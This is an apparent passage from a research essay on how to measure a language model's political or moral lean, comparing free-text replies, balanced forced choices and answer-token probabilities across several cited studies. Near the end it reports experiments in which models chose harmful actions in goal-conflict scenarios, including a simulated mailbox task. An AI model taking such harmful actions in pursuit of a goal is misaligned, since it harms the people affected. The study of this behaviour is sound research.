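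A signal that matches human respondents may not reveal the model's own lean. If a prompt describes a conservative Texan who strongly identifies as a Republican, a good prediction is a vote for Trump, whatever the model would say about Trump when answering for itself. A lean that affected every prediction would make the model less accurate. *EvalMORAAL* likewise asks about a country's norms, and the right answers for two countries can be opposites. Ahnert and colleagues note that their results may not carry over to studies of a model's own alignment.

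The two studies show how much of the information in a model each method recovers. If Qwen 2.5 7B can write down how a country views divorce, but comparing its probabilities largely misses this, the same comparison could miss a lean. The studies don't show how either method performs when a model refuses or hedges.

### Free text against ratings and balanced choices

Huang compared measures of the model's own judgment instead. The models read a moral dilemma and two courses of action, then wrote in their own words what they would do, with no scale, letters or yes/no options. Two other models, from different families, classified each reply as choosing one course, choosing the other, or not clearly committing to either.

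Both judges found a clear position in 97.5% of the 23,035 replies. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and where both found a commitment, they never assigned it to opposite sides. Changing the judges' labels or the order of the options didn't reverse any verdicts.

For each model and reasoning setting, Huang then correlated the stance in these written decisions with the numerical ratings across the dilemmas. The median correlation was 0.87, and it was the same with the binary answers after he balanced their wording and order.

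This is equally good evidence for free text and for balanced forced choices. In the two open models that Huang checked, answer frequencies closely followed the probabilities, so a balanced probability reading would probably also have agreed with the free text, at least where the model gave one of the listed answers. For such questions, balancing the forms may matter more than choosing between free text and token probabilities.

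The measures can also disagree about which course the model favours despite a correlation of 0.87. The correlation shows that they rank the dilemmas similarly, from those where the model most favours one course to those where it most favours the other. If the free-text scores were shifted 0.3 toward one side on every dilemma, the correlation would be the same, but the two measures would favour different courses on some close dilemmas.

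The experiment doesn't show what an unprompted hedge means, because Huang asked the models for a decision. A model that commits when asked what it would do may still give a balanced answer to an ordinary question about the same subject. Asking for a decision also made the judges' task easy. All 159 of their disagreements were about whether a reply committed to anything. Hedges can be much more common with political questions, so that judgment would affect far more of the results.

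### Whether forced choices predict conduct

A lean that matters should affect more than a model's answers to survey questions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, to see whether they work harder for outcomes they prefer in forced choices.

They first had each model choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, or funding one policy or another. From these choices they calculated a utility for each outcome, a number that rises the more often the model prefers that outcome. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the calculation, so each model's preferences formed a coherent ranking.

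The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. One version of the prompt named an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, and the other named one from the bottom third. Three language models compared the two texts without seeing the outcomes. The table also gives results for other changes to the prompt.

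| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Urging the model to do well against no such appeal | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to how well the models wrote, even when the gap in utility was large. The models could have written better, since urging them to do so worked in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Their writing did get worse when success would fund something harmful, but the researchers chose those outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, and didn't take them from each model's ranking. Letting the models reason before writing essays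 didn't change the main result.

A consistent set of forced choices therefore doesn't show that a model is motivated by what it chose, which is a reason not to treat a stable lean in answer-token probabilities as a goal. But Zhou and Ackerman's experiment measured how well the models wrote, not which side they took. A model could favour a lower retirement age in every argument it makes without writing any better when someone offers to fund one. The experiment also used the models' choices rather than token probabilities, and didn't include the most capable models.

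Advice is a closer match for a political lean. According to Zhou and Ackerman, a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and some of their refusals, while effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Results from economic games are also mixed. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to preference questions to predict the outcomes of their choices in the last round of each game. The predictions were most consistently off for the model's own payoff. For the partner's payoff and the environment, the error varied by game and model.

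Jaipersaud and Creager provide evidence on answer-token probabilities themselves. In one comparison, they kept the two-letter format but moved 94 conflicts between a goal and a harmful action from a short prompt into a fictional scenario. With d for the log-odds of the harmful option, the fitted relation was

d(scenario) ≈ −7.53 + 1.10 × d(short prompt)

If the harmful letter has a 98% probability for a conflict in the short prompt (log-odds of 4), it would have a probability of about 4% in the scenario (log-odds of about −3.1), so the favoured option reverses. But the conflicts where the model was most inclined toward harm in one format also tended to be those where it was most inclined toward harm in the other (rank correlation of 0.69).

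If political questions behave the same way, the odds could show which issues a model leans further left or right on, but not which side of an issue it favours. A change of context could move every reading up or down together, so zero log-odds would not be a fixed neutral point. A researcher would then have more reason to trust the ranking of 20 issues than the sign of any one reading.

The same study shows that behavior can fail to reveal a preference. When the model had to find the relevant facts in a simulated mailbox, it took the harmful action in only 2.8% of runs, but in 84% of runs it neither took nor refused that action. Someone who saw only the 2.8% might conclude that the model usually refuses to do harm. Similarly, a low rate of partisan statements can be mistaken for neutrality.

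### When to give each signal more weight

The written answer deserves more weight than the token probabilities when the aim is to learn how a chat model might influence its users. A researcher should sample many replies at the settings people use, classify hedges and refusals separately, and check whether seemingly balanced replies favour one side in their arguments. The written answer is also the safer choice when the answer options receive little of the total probability or when the favoured option changes with the order of the answers.

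Answer-token probabilities should get more weight when people will use the model through forced choices. A program that asks for "acceptable" or "unacceptable" and acts on the answer can't use a paragraph that weighs both sides. The relevant probabilities are those for that exact prompt, including any response-form bias, because the bias will also affect the program's decisions. A reading balanced over many response forms would describe the program's behaviour less accurately, even though it would better describe the model's stance.

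Probabilities are also useful for comparing versions of a model, such as before and after a change in training. If both versions have the same bias toward answering "A", it cancels out when the researcher subtracts one set of log-odds from the other, and the difference can reveal a shift too small to change any written reply. But training can also change the bias, so the researcher still has to measure both versions with balanced forms.

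When a model refuses or hedges, its answer-token odds should count as evidence of a lean only if they favor the same side of the issue when the question is reversed and predict the positions the model takes when it does answer. They can then provide information about the lean that the hedged text leaves out.
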